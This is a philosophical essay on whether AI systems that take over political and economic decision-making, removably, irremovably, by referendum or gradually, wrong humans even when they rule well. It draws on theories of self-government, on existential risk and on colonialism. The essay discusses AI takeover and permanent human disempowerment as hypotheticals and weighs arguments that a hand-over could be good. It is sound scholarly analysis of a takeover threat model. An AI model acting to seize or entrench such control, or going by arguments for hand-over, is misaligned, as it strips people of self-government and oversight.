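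A constitution that no living person can amend may be easier to judge than the algorithm. Thomas Jefferson objected to rule by the dead, even though a dead author, like the algorithm, is nobody's superior. Kolodny thinks that rigid constitutions are objectionable only for their effects. The algorithm is stipulated to have excellent effects, so anyone who still objects to it has to explain what people lose, and whether they lose it individually or only collectively.

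### Goods that nobody can have alone

Many goods serve a whole neighbourhood but benefit each person separately. A street lamp stops one walker from tripping and helps another find her keys, and its value is the sum of such benefits. The flood wall is a good of this kind. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued in "Irreducibly Social Goods" (1990) that some goods can't be divided into separate benefits to individuals. For example, nobody can be witty in a language that nobody else speaks. One person's wit depends on meanings that many people share, and Taylor thought it a mistake to treat a shared culture as only a means to things that individuals enjoy. Friendship is another example, since two people aren't friends unless both understand that they are.

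In a 1987 essay, Jeremy Waldron asked whether similar goods, which he called communal, could be human rights. One of his examples is the conviviality of a good party. Suppose forty neighbours hold a street party every summer. Part of what each enjoys is that the others are enjoying it with her. If actors took the places of thirty-nine neighbours one year, the fortieth might be just as happy until she found out, but there would be no shared enjoyment. Waldron concluded that no guest could claim such a good as her individual right, though a group perhaps could.

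Now suppose the council bans the party for no good reason. If it had wrongly taken everyone's lawnmower, it could return them one household at a time, but it can't give the party back to one neighbour. This suggests that a loss is separately describable if someone could restore what was lost to one person without restoring anything to the others. The complaints about domination and legitimacy concern losses of this kind. If the AI put one resident beyond its reach and stopped taxing her, she would have no master and no unauthorised ruler. But it could not give self-government back to her alone, because letting her set the budget by herself would make her a dictator.

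So a list of losses that someone could repair one at a time would leave out self-government. But the residents may still be the only victims. A street party needs many people, but the people it benefits are the forty who come. An individualist can say the same about self-government, so we still need to know whom it is good for.

### For whom self-government is good

Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*, begin with encompassing groups, whose culture shapes most of life, from cooking and careers to what spouses expect of each other. People grow up in the culture, other members recognise them as belonging, and membership affects how they see themselves. Nobody has to achieve anything to belong, although being a good member, such as a good Irishman, is an accomplishment. Nations usually qualify, as do some religious groups, but the fiction-reading public and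 the supporters of Tottenham Hotspur don't.

Margalit and Raz think these groups have interests that can't be reduced to those of their members. If an American moon landing makes the world admire the United States more, that serves the country's interest in its reputation, even if no American is better off. But they also hold that a group's interests matter morally only because of their value to individuals, which counts against treating the group as a victim in its own right. They justify self-government by its usefulness. Depending on history, a group that runs its own affairs can sometimes protect its culture and its members' self-respect better than outsiders would.

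Margalit and Raz consider an argument that self-government is also valuable in itself. On this argument, people's well-being depends on expressing their membership of a group in public, and politics is an essential part of public life, so the group needs a government of its own. Margalit and Raz answer that people can express their membership politically in a state they share with other groups. People may also stay out of politics in normal times, although a moral crisis can create a duty to take part, as it did for Germans who could have opposed Nazism under the Weimar Republic. They think the intrinsic value lies in having the option of political activity, which must remain open to every adult.

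The contented country has closed off most of that option, so on Margalit and Raz's account its members have grounds for complaint even if their culture is thriving. But these are individuals' complaints, and other worthwhile activities might make up for the loss. The account explains why a group's fortunes matter, but it doesn't support the claim that the group is wronged beyond the harm to its members.

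Anna Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, gives more weight to people's relation to their institutions. She developed her associative view to explain why colonial peoples had a right to independence. It holds that people need to be able to affirm the institutions that govern them as their own. Stilz connects this need with "maker" interests, her term for interests in taking part in shared political projects that one values. A woman who spends a winter building a boat with friends has an interest of this kind, and might reasonably refuse to swap the boat for a better one from a factory.

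In *Territorial Sovereignty*, Stilz says that Denmark would have a right to remain independent of Sweden even if the two countries' laws and values were indistinguishable. People who share a political will are normally committed to governing themselves together with particular people, so identical laws could still come from the wrong government. Her view therefore gives people more reason than Margalit and Raz's does to refuse an offer of equally good rule. But Stilz presents the interest in making things together as an interest of individuals, so the value of sharing in a project belongs to the individuals who take part.

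The contented residents pose a difficulty for Stilz because they might sincerely affirm the AI's rule. She worries most about groups who remain persistently alienated from their institutions, and the residents don't feel alienated. *Justifying self-determination*, a recent article in the *European Journal of Political Theory*, argues that alienation depends on structure rather than feeling. People can be alienated if political arrangements place their group in a position that injures their civic standing. On that account, contented people might be alienated without knowing it. The account is harder to apply when the group includes everybody, since people usually judge someone's civic standing by comparing it with other people's. Stilz could also point out that affirming the AI's rule is different from helping to create it.

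### Joint authorship

Lovett and Zuehl think that part of a good life is being its author. On their view, choosing a career is better than getting the same one by lottery, even if the lottery picks well. Politics poses a problem, because no single citizen decides what the state does. If authorship requires control, millions of people can't all author the same law.

Their answer is that people can be authors together. Two people who share a house may form a joint intention to paint it blue, which on Lovett and Zuehl's preferred account has three parts:

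1. Each aims at their painting the house together.
2. Each has a plan to contribute, and the plans fit together. One will paint the front and back, and the other the sides.
3. Each is ready to carry out her part if she thinks the other will do enough for it to be worthwhile.

If these attitudes bring about a blue house in the normal way, both people are its authors, even though neither would have painted the house or chose the colour alone. Lovett and Zuehl apply the same idea to the American pension system. Suppose many Democratic voters in 1932 shared the aim of creating it and planned to vote for Franklin Roosevelt if enough others would. If their votes led to the 1935 law that created it, those voters were the system's joint authors.

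This account gives a different answer to the puzzle about the tiny chance of casting a deciding vote. Lovett and Zuehl argue that a citizen's authorship depends on how much the joint intention affected the result, which can be a great deal because so many people share that intention. She must make some causal contribution herself, as each atom in a thrown brick contributes to breaking a window, but her authorship isn't proportional to her own influence.

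One might object that this makes it acceptable for the whole country to vote on whom a woman marries, since she would be a joint author of the choice. Lovett and Zuehl reply that she would often lose the vote, and that even when she won, she could easily have lost. People want more secure authorship over their own marriages than a vote can provide, but they can't all have such secure authorship over the law.

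Some philosophers think the value of self-government belongs to the group itself. Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman base it on an irreducibly collective right of self-determination. If they are right, someone who takes over a country could wrong the people as a body. Lovett and Zuehl reject the idea of a People with a will distinct from every citizen's, because they find it mysterious how that entity's autonomy would serve any citizen's interest in autonomy. They hold that the joint intentions belong to individuals, and that carrying them out is good for those individuals.

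Even so, their account comes closer to a distinct wrong than the complaints about domination or legitimacy do, because nobody could restore joint authorship to one resident at a time. An individualist could still write "lost her share in joint authorship" on every resident's list, but a million such entries would describe one shared loss. Similarly, if a thief takes a car that a couple own together, each can truthfully report a stolen car, even though only one car is missing. Whether the shared loss counts as something beyond individual losses depends on how strictly we read "separately", but it is not an extra loss that falls on nobody in particular.

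However, the loss of a good is a wrong only if someone had a claim to it. Maguire (2024), in *Self-Determination and the Value of Nationality*, argues that people in an intrinsically valuable relationship have a claim, based on respect, to run it themselves, and that fellow nationals are in such a relationship. A couple could make this complaint about a stranger who secretly rearranged their marriage, even if they got on better afterwards. Lovett and Zuehl also suggest that people may be owed self-government even if they would use it badly, as parents may owe grown children the chance to make their own decisions. These claims matter in the equal-welfare case because more leisure or better health might make up for what lost authorship takes from a life without showing that anyone was entitled to make the exchange.

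### The test of perfect prediction

In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story "Franchise", a supercomputer called Multivac has replaced elections. It processes a vast amount of information, chooses one citizen as the voter of the year, interviews him briefly and works out who should govern. Suppose the AI in the contented country goes further and enacts exactly the laws the residents would have chosen. It is not obvious that they have stopped governing themselves, since they live under the same laws as before.

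*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud 2025), also titled *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, examines early steps in this direction. One is Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding. It infers how participants would vote on statements they haven't seen, reportedly with 75 to 80 per cent accuracy. Predicting the result of a referendum is much easier than predicting each person's vote. Suppose 520,000 people in an electorate of a million favour a law, and a machine has an 80 per cent chance of being right about each voter. It will correctly count about 416,000 supporters and mistake about 96,000 opponents for supporters, for a total of 512,000. If its mistakes are independent, chance will typically move that total by only about 400, so the machine would almost certainly predict the right result while being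 wrong about roughly 200,000 people. Real mistakes often share a cause, which would make such a machine less reliable.

Whether a correct prediction is enough depends on a distinction that Lafont (2020), in *Democracy without Shortcuts*, takes from Kolodny. Laws *correspond* to people's wishes if they match them, and people have *contributory influence* if their wishes help to produce the laws. For example, a man's brother might know him well enough to predict whom he would propose to next spring, and propose to her now on his behalf. She accepts, and the couple are as happy as they would have been if the man had proposed himself. He has the engagement he would have chosen, even though he did not propose.

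A defender of Multivac could reply that the residents' wishes do influence the laws. If they came to want longer school holidays, the machine would detect the change and lengthen the holidays. Lovett and Zuehl say that if a third party constantly arranges the world so that people's joint intentions come true, the people may not count as its authors. They admit that it is hard to define where authorship ends. Their account of joint intention gives a clearer reason to deny that Multivac's residents are authors. The residents have nothing to do, so they have no plans to contribute and no need to respond to what others will do. Forty neighbours who each wish for a street party haven't organised one, even if the council holds one for them. Multivac can satisfy millions of matching wishes, but the residents have no joint intention, so they are not joint authors of the result.

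Revel and Pénigaud raise a further problem, which is that there may be no single collective choice to predict. Suppose seven people rank three uses for an empty site:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Park | Library | Car park |
| 2 | Library | Car park | Park |
| 1 | Car park | Library | Park |

If each person votes only for their favourite, the park wins with four votes. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, the library wins by nine points to eight. Both methods are reasonable, so knowing everyone's ranking isn't enough to tell what the seven want as a group. Preferences also change with the setting, so a secret ballot and a show of hands can produce different results.

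Multivac's designers could avoid this difficulty by having it predict the outcome of the voting system that the country used before. That might work in the first year. After thirty years, though, it would be carrying out the will of imaginary voters who had spent that time arguing, campaigning and living with their mistakes, which the real residents had not done. If it followed the residents' present wishes instead, it would be following people who had never had to think a law through.

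It would also be harder to disagree. When a president claims to speak for the people, opponents can deny the claim and try to disprove it at the next election. Revel and Pénigaud think democracy needs this gap between the people and whoever represents them. If everybody believed that Multivac's laws were the people's will, a protester would seem to be contradicting the people she belongs to. Revel and Pénigaud would let AI summaries of public opinion inform debate but would not make them binding. They also point out that a voter decides for herself how to express her preference on a ballot, and that anyone can understand how officials add the ballots up.

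Perfect prediction therefore preserves what the people would choose but not their self-government. Margalit and Raz could be fairly satisfied with it if the group flourished and people could still take part in some political activity, and Stilz's theory might permit it if people affirmed the arrangement. Lovett and Zuehl must reject it as a substitute for joint authorship.

### Whether humanity can be a victim

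The examples so far have been about a country, but Bales's disenfranchisement happens to the whole species, and it is doubtful whether humanity has a collective will for anyone to override. Lazar distinguishes groups like Meta, which have some internal structure such as rules for making decisions, from aggregates like Facebook's users, which don't. An aggregate can be subject to someone's power, but it can't decide how to respond. Humanity looks much more like an aggregate than a group.

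Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) explains why having members with opinions isn't enough to make a group an agent. The group also has to form reasonably consistent judgements of its own, and majority voting doesn't guarantee that it will. Suppose three councillors consider whether to build a flood wall:

| Councillor | The river will flood | If it will flood, we should build | We should build |
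|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor is consistent, but the majority accepts two premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. To act as one agent, the council needs a procedure for noticing and settling such conflicts. As Revel and Pénigaud explain, List and Pettit also expect a group agent to speak for itself coherently, so that others know what to expect of it. Companies, churches and unions can do this, but humanity has no such procedure. The United Nations brings governments together, but many of them don't answer to the people they govern.

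Humanity isn't an encompassing group in Margalit and Raz's sense either. It has no single culture that shapes everyone's tastes and careers. People also don't identify one another as humans, because everyone they meet is human, though they might start to if they were ruled by machines.

If only organised groups can be collective victims, an AI that took over every country would wrong each political community, but humanity would not be a further victim. This makes little difference to the case of the contented country, because the budget was its own people's to decide. It matters more in Bales's galactic case, where AIs settle the Milky Way. If every state on Earth still governs itself, no community has lost control of its own affairs, so on this view there is no collective victim.

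One might argue that humanity should still have had a say. Stilz's *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* defines the all-affected principle as the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to take part in making it. Some decisions affect everybody, so the principle could create a worldwide electorate even though humanity isn't an agent. Stilz thinks proposals to redraw political boundaries on this basis face serious problems. In the galactic case, the principle might also let Adelstein's digital minds outvote humans.

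Lovett and Zuehl's account offers a better reply, because joint authorship requires only that people share an aim, have compatible plans and are somewhat ready to respond to one another. People in different countries can meet those conditions. The doctors, villagers and officials who worked together to eradicate smallpox can count as joint authors of a world without it, though humanity did not act as a single agent. If AI systems made all such joint efforts impossible, many people across the world would lose something together.

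But this reply supports only a weak complaint on humanity's behalf. Lovett and Zuehl hold that people share less authorship when they disagree more, and they expect larger populations to disagree more. So they have a reason to prefer local decisions, other things being equal. A town or country that lost self-government would usually lose more of this good than humanity would by losing influence over distant galaxies, since humanity had never jointly decided how to use them.

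### Whether there is much self-government to lose

Even within a country, people may have less collective control than the theory suggests. Lafont takes citizens' widespread discontent as a sign that they urgently need more democratic control, and cites research showing that American politicians misjudge what their constituents want on prominent issues. People under a dictatorship have even less control. Lovett and Zuehl regard Saddam Hussein as the author of Iraq's invasion of Iran. Most Iraqis had no joint authorship, so they would not have lost any if an AI had replaced him.

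Adam Lovett's *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens* (2020) makes the objection harder to dismiss. Lovett argues that if voters are as ignorant and irrational as many political scientists think, they don't know what their political choices will bring about, and others influence those choices in ways that undermine voters' independence. Democracy would then lack this part of its value, and an AI ruler that ended elections would be taking away little self-government.

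Defenders of self-government can answer that people may author the broad outlines of policy even if they don't follow the details. British voters disagree about whether the National Health Service should get £190 billion or £200 billion, but most of them can share the intention that it exist. Laws also accumulate, so a citizen whose party lost the last election may still live under laws she helped bring about earlier. Lovett and Zuehl concede that this does little for minorities who always lose.

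They can also appeal to the two parts of Chan and colleagues' definition. Citizens who make poor use of their power can learn more, organise and change how their institutions work. A ruler who can't be removed takes away that possibility as well as whatever use people were making of their power. Disempowerment includes losing power that people would otherwise have had, so using their power poorly now doesn't show that they have nothing to lose.

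That answer is convincing about the capacity but leaves the size of the loss uncertain. On this view, an AI would take more from a country whose citizens understood and shaped its laws than from one whose citizens had stopped paying attention, and least from people with no prospect of ever governing themselves.

This has an awkward consequence for gradual disempowerment. Suppose a city lets AI systems decide planning applications, then school places and finally the whole budget. By the time it hands over the budget, its citizens may be so out of practice at governing that they seem to lose very little. If we compare each year only with the year before, the loss may never look large, even if citizens began by governing the city and ended with no part in it. We have to compare what they have at the end with what they had at the beginning, or with what they could have had by then.

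### Self-government in the four variants

Lovett and Zuehl's comparison of two kinds of popular autocrat applies closely to AI rulers. In some small societies, elders may have governed only as long as everyone else accepted them. If so, the others were joint authors of the arrangement, though not of the elders' particular decisions unless they shaped those too. People ruled by an AI they can remove are in the same position. They have given up much of the practice of self-government, which is a loss on this view, but they have kept the capacity for it. If they can resume governing whenever enough of them want to, it is hard to see who has wronged them.

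The irremovable AI is like a popular dictator who would stay in power even if he became unpopular. His power doesn't depend on his subjects' support, so they author very little. It makes only a small difference if the AI consults people and always happens to agree with them. Lovett and Zuehl imagine a country that elects a right-wing party, which a foreign power would have installed by a coup if the Communists had won. The voters got the government they chose, but their authorship was impaired because they couldn't have had another. Stilz's verdict depends more on whether residents affirm the AI's rule, and a generation that stopped affirming it would have no remedy. Margalit and Raz would object that residents no longer have a real option of political action.

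In the referendum case, the people who voted for the AI jointly authored the hand-over, which may be the most important thing an electorate has ever done, but they do not author the laws that follow. Their grandchildren author neither the hand-over nor the laws, and live under the result of a vote held before they were born.

A committee of seven that runs a state can govern itself. Its members can share aims, divide the work and respond to one another, so they are joint authors of everything the state does. The millions outside the committee have no more part in those acts than they would have under the AI. On Stilz's view, they might more easily think of the government as their own if the seven spoke their language and had grown up among them, but they would still have had no part in making it.

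## The view that permanence makes the loss different in kind

Peoples have lost self-government before and got it back. Estonia lost its independence in 1940 and regained it in 1991, so a woman born there in 1940 lived for half a century under rulers Estonians could not remove, but her grandchildren can vote. If people voted for an AI that could never be removed, none of their descendants would get that chance. Writers on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's whole future, think a large enough loss belongs in the same class as extinction if it is permanent, even if everyone survives.

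Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In *The Precipice* (2020), he describes losing this potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures. Those futures might contain no humans, humans without civilisation, or a working civilisation stuck for ever in a form with little or no value.

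A catastrophe that destroys humanity's potential need not hurt anyone at first, because potential concerns what could still happen. In a passage quoted in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Ord compares it to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer that day, but the decision may ruin the rest of her life. Ord adds that if humanity could become much better than it is now, merely freezing civilisation in its present state would be an existential catastrophe.

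People who permanently lost control could no longer correct their mistakes, so they might miss out on a much better future. Bostrom points out that we may be badly confused about which futures are best, so it is very valuable to keep the ability to recognise value and steer towards it. He imagines a completely reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might pick a future that looked ideal but was in fact dismal. Many educated Europeans in 1700, given the same offer, would have wished for a world in which women never voted.

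### The last survivors and the last decision

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because survivors could rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. If civilisation lasted that long and its whole history were scaled down to a day, everything so far would take up less than a second.

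With eight billion people alive, the war with survivors would kill about 7.9 billion. Killing the other 80 million would add far fewer deaths, but no one would be born afterward. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, there could be at least 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length. That is over a million times the number of deaths in the war with survivors.

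Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. The participants thought humanity should prevent its own extinction, but did not find it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction that allowed recovery. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), about two-thirds of American participants called extinction within a century a bad outcome, while about a quarter called it neither good nor bad. Parfit's argument doesn't depend on popular agreement, but its defenders can't claim that everyone already believes it.

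A similar comparison applies to control. Suppose AI systems come to make 99 per cent of a population's political and economic decisions, but people can still take them back and do so after a century. Now suppose the systems make all the decisions and nobody can ever take any back. The extra one per cent might cover only minor decisions, such as park opening hours, but if it includes the power to take back the other 99 per cent, losing it turns a century without self-government into a billion years without it. Losing the last means of recovery can therefore matter more than all the earlier losses together, for much the same reason that killing the last survivors can.

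Parfit's final step destroys friendship, music, science and everything else that people might have enjoyed, but people who permanently lost control could still have all of these. How much they would lose in the last step depends on how much of a good future consists in governing themselves or requires it.

### When recovery stops being realistic

An October 2026 analysis, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of regaining it. This excludes dependence alone, such as that of a hospital that can't run without its software. It also excludes temporary delegation and any interruption of control that ends, such as a government letting an AI manage the economy for ten years and then taking the job back. People can have influence without supervising every action, but they need a practical ability,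 through suitable institutions, to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates.

The analysis separates how much influence people have now from how likely they are to avoid losing it for good. A population under a brutal but fragile regime may have very little influence and excellent prospects of regaining it, while a comfortable democracy may have plenty of influence today and poor prospects of keeping it. A very low estimated chance of recovery does not prove that the loss is permanent, and neither would three hundred years of unbroken AI rule without some explanation of why people could never end it.

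People might also be unable to tell that they had passed the point of no return. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes a world dictatorship that advanced AI has made impossible to overthrow. Only the inner circle knows this, so everyone else still reasonably hopes that the resistance will win. Greaves's intuition is that the catastrophe happens when the dictators take over, and that people who learn the truth later are only finding out about it. Similarly, residents might believe they could remove their AI ruler for decades after they no longer could.

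Recovery can also be unlikely but still possible. In another of Greaves's cases, people have about a one per cent chance of overthrowing a dictatorship that will otherwise last until humanity dies out. She thinks this is still an existential catastrophe. If she is right, gradual disempowerment may have no step comparable to killing the last survivors. As officials forgot how to draft a budget and citizens got used to not being consulted, the chance of recovery might fall from 90 per cent to 60, then 20, then 1. Each drop could matter a great deal, but no single drop would have to mark the point where a temporary loss became permanent.

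### A very large loss of the same kind

Greaves's treatment of unlikely recovery leads to the main objection to this view. She asks what "potential" could mean. If it meant the best future still possible, the dictatorship with a one per cent chance of overthrow would destroy none of it, since the best future could still happen. She concludes that losing potential has to mean losing expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by how likely each is. Let E be the expected value of the future as things stand, E_C its expected value if some event C happens, and E_X its expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly dies out. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

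E − E_C > α(E − E_X)

where α is a large fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.9.

Suppose, for example, that the future is worth 100 as things stand and 0 if humanity dies out, and that a dictatorship would reduce it to 5 unless someone overthrew it, which would restore it to 100. With a one per cent chance of overthrow, the expected value is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5, or about 6. The loss is about 94, which makes the dictatorship an existential catastrophe even if α is 0.9. With a 60 per cent chance of overthrow, the expected value is 62 and the loss is 38, which is too small to count even if α is 0.5. Both dictatorships do the same things to the people living under them, but only the first is an existential catastrophe, because it is more likely to last.

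On this account, permanence matters because it makes losses large. Greaves shows that a loss could be just as large without being permanent. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and dies, after which life returns to normal. This might reduce expected value as much as extinction would. She suggests that we might still want to reserve the term "existential catastrophe" for permanent losses, because they include all the cases that people realistically worry about. That would be a reason to use the term this way, but it would not show that permanent losses are a different kind of evil.

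A permanent loss of control might not be an existential catastrophe. Suppose self-government accounts for a tenth of the value of humanity's future, and everything else goes equally well under AI rule. The loss is then 10 out of 100, well below either threshold. On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives, it would still be as bad as losing 10¹⁵ of them. Convergence Analysis puts partial losses like this in a separate category of lasting but non-existential changes, and adds that "non-existential" doesn't mean unimportant.

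Someone could reply that the last step takes away something different from the earlier ones. After the earlier steps, people no longer govern themselves but still have the capacity to, like a pianist who hasn't played for a year. The last step removes that capacity, as losing her hands would for the pianist. This is a real difference in what people lose, but it doesn't follow that the loss wrongs them in a new way, or that nothing could make up for it.

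### Permanent arrangements that destroy no potential

Permanence is bad only if it closes off something worth having. The eradication of smallpox was meant to be permanent, and few people regret that. If an AI ruler would always govern wisely and leave people free to flourish, it might protect humanity's potential instead of destroying it.

On Bostrom's definition, the rise of AI successors with excellent lives need not be an existential catastrophe, because by "humanity" he means intelligent life that originated on Earth. He does count a rich civilisation of machines that feel nothing as a failure, because there might be nobody in it to benefit from the wealth. Greaves goes a little further, noting that even a takeover by unfeeling AI after humans died out need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with very good lives. Bostrom also says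 it is not a conceptual truth that existential catastrophes are bad, since one might prevent another that would have been worse.

The idea can even count against human control. If Adelstein is right that a hand-over would lead to a far better future, then humans who kept power for ever would themselves destroy humanity's potential. Ord's remark about freezing civilisation in its present state would apply to them.

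So calling permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe takes a further judgement about value. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that one has to decide which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Bostrom's genie gives a strong practical reason to avoid any irreversible choice while we are unsure what is valuable. But that reason no longer applies if we stipulate, as in the equal-welfare case, that the AI's rule really is as good as it looks.

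### Whether anything could make up for lost autonomy

The objection about size assumes that we can weigh control against other goods. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that no reward can adequately compensate for the loss of autonomy. If so, we can't measure the loss by counting self-government as a tenth of a good future, because no amount of the other nine-tenths would make up for losing it.

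Krook imagines a benevolent AI, much cleverer than people, that chooses their dinners, partners and jobs well. People can either decide for themselves and do worse, or obey the AI and gradually lose the skill of deciding. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian to run the affairs of someone it judges incapable of running them. A judge ended the singer Britney Spears's conservatorship after thirteen years. If an AI became conservator of the whole human race, no outside court could end the arrangement.

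Krook's main argument concerns the "happy slave". Defenders of slavery in the American South claimed that enslaved people were content and had food and shelter in return for their freedom. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook concludes that people deprived of freedom can't be truly happy. If so, the enslaved lacked happiness as well as freedom, and the example can't show whether real happiness would have made up for the loss. Testing that would require imagining a truly happy slave, who Krook thinks could not exist. Most people would still condemn her enslavement. That supports the claim that slavery wrongs people however they feel, which is different from the claim that nothing could outweigh a loss of autonomy.

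People's ordinary choices also count against the claim in its general form. Krook describes how they let software pick their songs and films, and how dating apps are testing automatic matchmaking. He cites a study of insurance claims in which Waymo's driverless cars had 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury than cars with human drivers. A passenger who gives up the steering wheel for that much safety doesn't seem to have made a mistake. Krook worries about a car that refuses to take someone to her best friend's birthday party because it is raining. Many people would resent that, but far fewer would mind if the road were under two metres of water. People seem to weigh freedom against safety, and to accept less freedom when the danger is great enough.

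Krook could answer that these trades are small and easy to reverse. Someone having a hip replaced gives up all control of her body for a few hours, but she would refuse to give it up for life in exchange for any number of such benefits. The claim is much more plausible when it is limited to a complete and permanent loss of autonomy. But the patient also accepts a very small risk of never waking up. If nothing could compensate for a permanent loss of autonomy, then on the usual way of weighing risks, even a one-in-a-million chance of it should outweigh the benefit of a new hip. Krook's defender would have to say either that patients are wrong to accept this risk or that very small risks should not be weighed in the usual way.

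It is also unclear how much of this applies to the contented country, where residents choose their own dinners, partners and jobs but have lost control of common affairs. People already trade some of that control for other goods. Voters accept central banks that set interest rates without asking them, and treaties that limit what their parliaments can do. This suggests that they treat collective control as one important good among others. It doesn't show that they would give up all control permanently, because they usually keep some way of changing the bank's mandate or leaving the treaty.

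### Whom permanence wrongs

If Krook were right, no gain could offset the loss, but it might still not wrong anyone. Bostrom and Ord likewise describe how bad certain futures would be, not who would have a complaint about them. In Parfit's example of a war that kills everyone, the victims are wronged, but the 10¹⁶ people who might have lived later never exist, so it is hard to see how they could be wronged.

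Under permanent AI rule, later generations still exist. If rule by an irremovable AI wrongs people, it may wrong every generation, subject to the question of how a choice made before people were born can bind them. But a woman who lives her whole life under the AI is under the same rule whether it collapses ten years after her death or never. She may care what happens to her grandchildren, but her own complaint about domination or legitimacy is the same in both cases. Permanence increases the number of people with that complaint.

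A wrong can also be worse because nobody can put it right. A court that imprisons an innocent man can release him and pay him compensation, but a court that executes him can do neither. This is a good reason to be more careful about executions, but the wrong in both cases is punishing him for something he didn't do. Taking away someone's means of redress may be a further wrong, as when a company cheats a customer and then shreds the records she needs to sue. But a ruler who abolished all appeals for only a year would also wrong people in this way.

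The best case for a wrong that depends on permanence itself starts from duties between generations. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who regards the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. Bostrom adds that we may have a duty as custodians to pass on what we inherited. Suppose a trustee may lease a family's land for ten years but has no right to give it away. Giving it away would wrong the family, even if the new owner let them go on living there. If each generation holds self-government in trust for the next, it may likewise delegate power for a time but may not give it up permanently.

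On this argument, permanence affects whether there is a wrong at all, not only how serious it is. But the argument depends on the terms of the trust. Some trustees are allowed to sell land if the family will do better from the proceeds, and an individualist would say that each generation owes its successors good lives, not any particular form of government. Anyone who thinks it owes them self-government needs a reason other than the permanence of the loss. The wrong is also one committed by the people who gave power away, so if an AI seized power despite everyone's best efforts, no generation would have broken the trust.

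### Which rulers would last for ever

A removable AI does not permanently disempower people, however heavily they depend on it, as long as they keep the skills and the readiness to act together that make removing it a realistic option.

If the irremovable AI really will last, it meets both conditions for permanent disempowerment within its own country. That alone would not be an existential catastrophe, because people elsewhere could still govern themselves and might come to the residents' aid. If AIs of this kind ruled everywhere, humanity would have lost its control for good. But in the equal-welfare case people live as well as they would have under self-government, so the loss would be an existential catastrophe only if self-government, apart from its effects on welfare, made up most of the value of humanity's future. Someone who accepted Krook's claim and extended it from personal to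 collective autonomy could condemn the arrangement without deciding whether self-government has that much value.

The loss is just as permanent if people approve it in a referendum. Like people making a wish to Bostrom's genie, voters can agree to something and still choose badly. Ord counts "desired dystopias", such as a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion, among existential catastrophes. On the trust argument, a referendum might even make the loss worse, because an identifiable generation would have knowingly given away what it was supposed to pass on.

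The committee of seven human rulers is stipulated to be as hard to remove as the AI, so its successors must be too. Ordinarily, human rulers would be easier to outlast than an AI, since they would grow old and each succession would give people a chance to change the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* doesn't specify how influence must be spread among people for humanity to count as having it, so it doesn't settle whether seven rulers would be enough. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions depend on how good a future the committee leaves open, and that future is stipulated to be as good as the one under the AI.

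## Whether good rule removes the wrong: the comparison with colonialism

No AI system has governed a country, but empires have taken control of common affairs from whole populations. Defenders of these empires often claimed they governed well. Stilz recalls that the American occupiers of the Philippines said they were working for "the well-being, prosperity, and the happiness of the Philippine people". After 1919, a League of Nations commission checked whether some colonial powers were ruling in their subjects' interests. It publicised abuses, though its members were often former colonial administrators. A French critic of forced labour wrote in 1934 that he wanted to purify colonial rule because he thought it just in principle.

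Colonial rule was often horrific. In King Leopold's Congo, officials held families hostage until the men brought in enough wild rubber, and up to half the population died. We need no special theory to condemn this, since murder and kidnapping are wrong whoever commits them. Philosophers have therefore asked whether anything would have been wrong with an empire as kind as its defenders claimed, which is as close as history comes to the equal-welfare case. If such an empire would still have wronged its subjects, an AI that governs well may wrong its subjects too.

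### Terms that only one side sets

The political theorist Lea Ypi argued in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013) that colonial powers create and uphold a political association that denies its members equal and reciprocal terms. She doesn't base this on rights to land, partly because early defenders of colonies appealed to such rights too. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel, for example, thought settlers could take land in North America because its peoples roamed over more of it than they needed. Ypi starts instead from Immanuel Kant's view that strangers may offer to trade or form political ties with anyone, but may not force or trick people into accepting.

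The Treaty of Waitangi, which British officials and Māori chiefs signed in 1840, shows how an offer can go wrong without violence. In the English text, the chiefs gave up sovereignty to Queen Victoria. In the Māori text, they gave up only the government of their land and kept the full exercise of their chieftainship, which is close to what sovereignty means today.

An association can fail Ypi's standard in how it begins or in how it operates. To show why good results don't repair a bad beginning, she compares colonial rule with forced marriage. Suppose parents force their daughter to marry a man who drinks and bullies her. They regret it, so they end the marriage and force her to marry someone richer and more sophisticated. She is better off, but she still had no say in whom she married. Ypi allows that a large enough improvement might sometimes outweigh this kind of wrong, but she claims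 that the wrong remains, and that an empire commits it even when it replaces a local tyrant.
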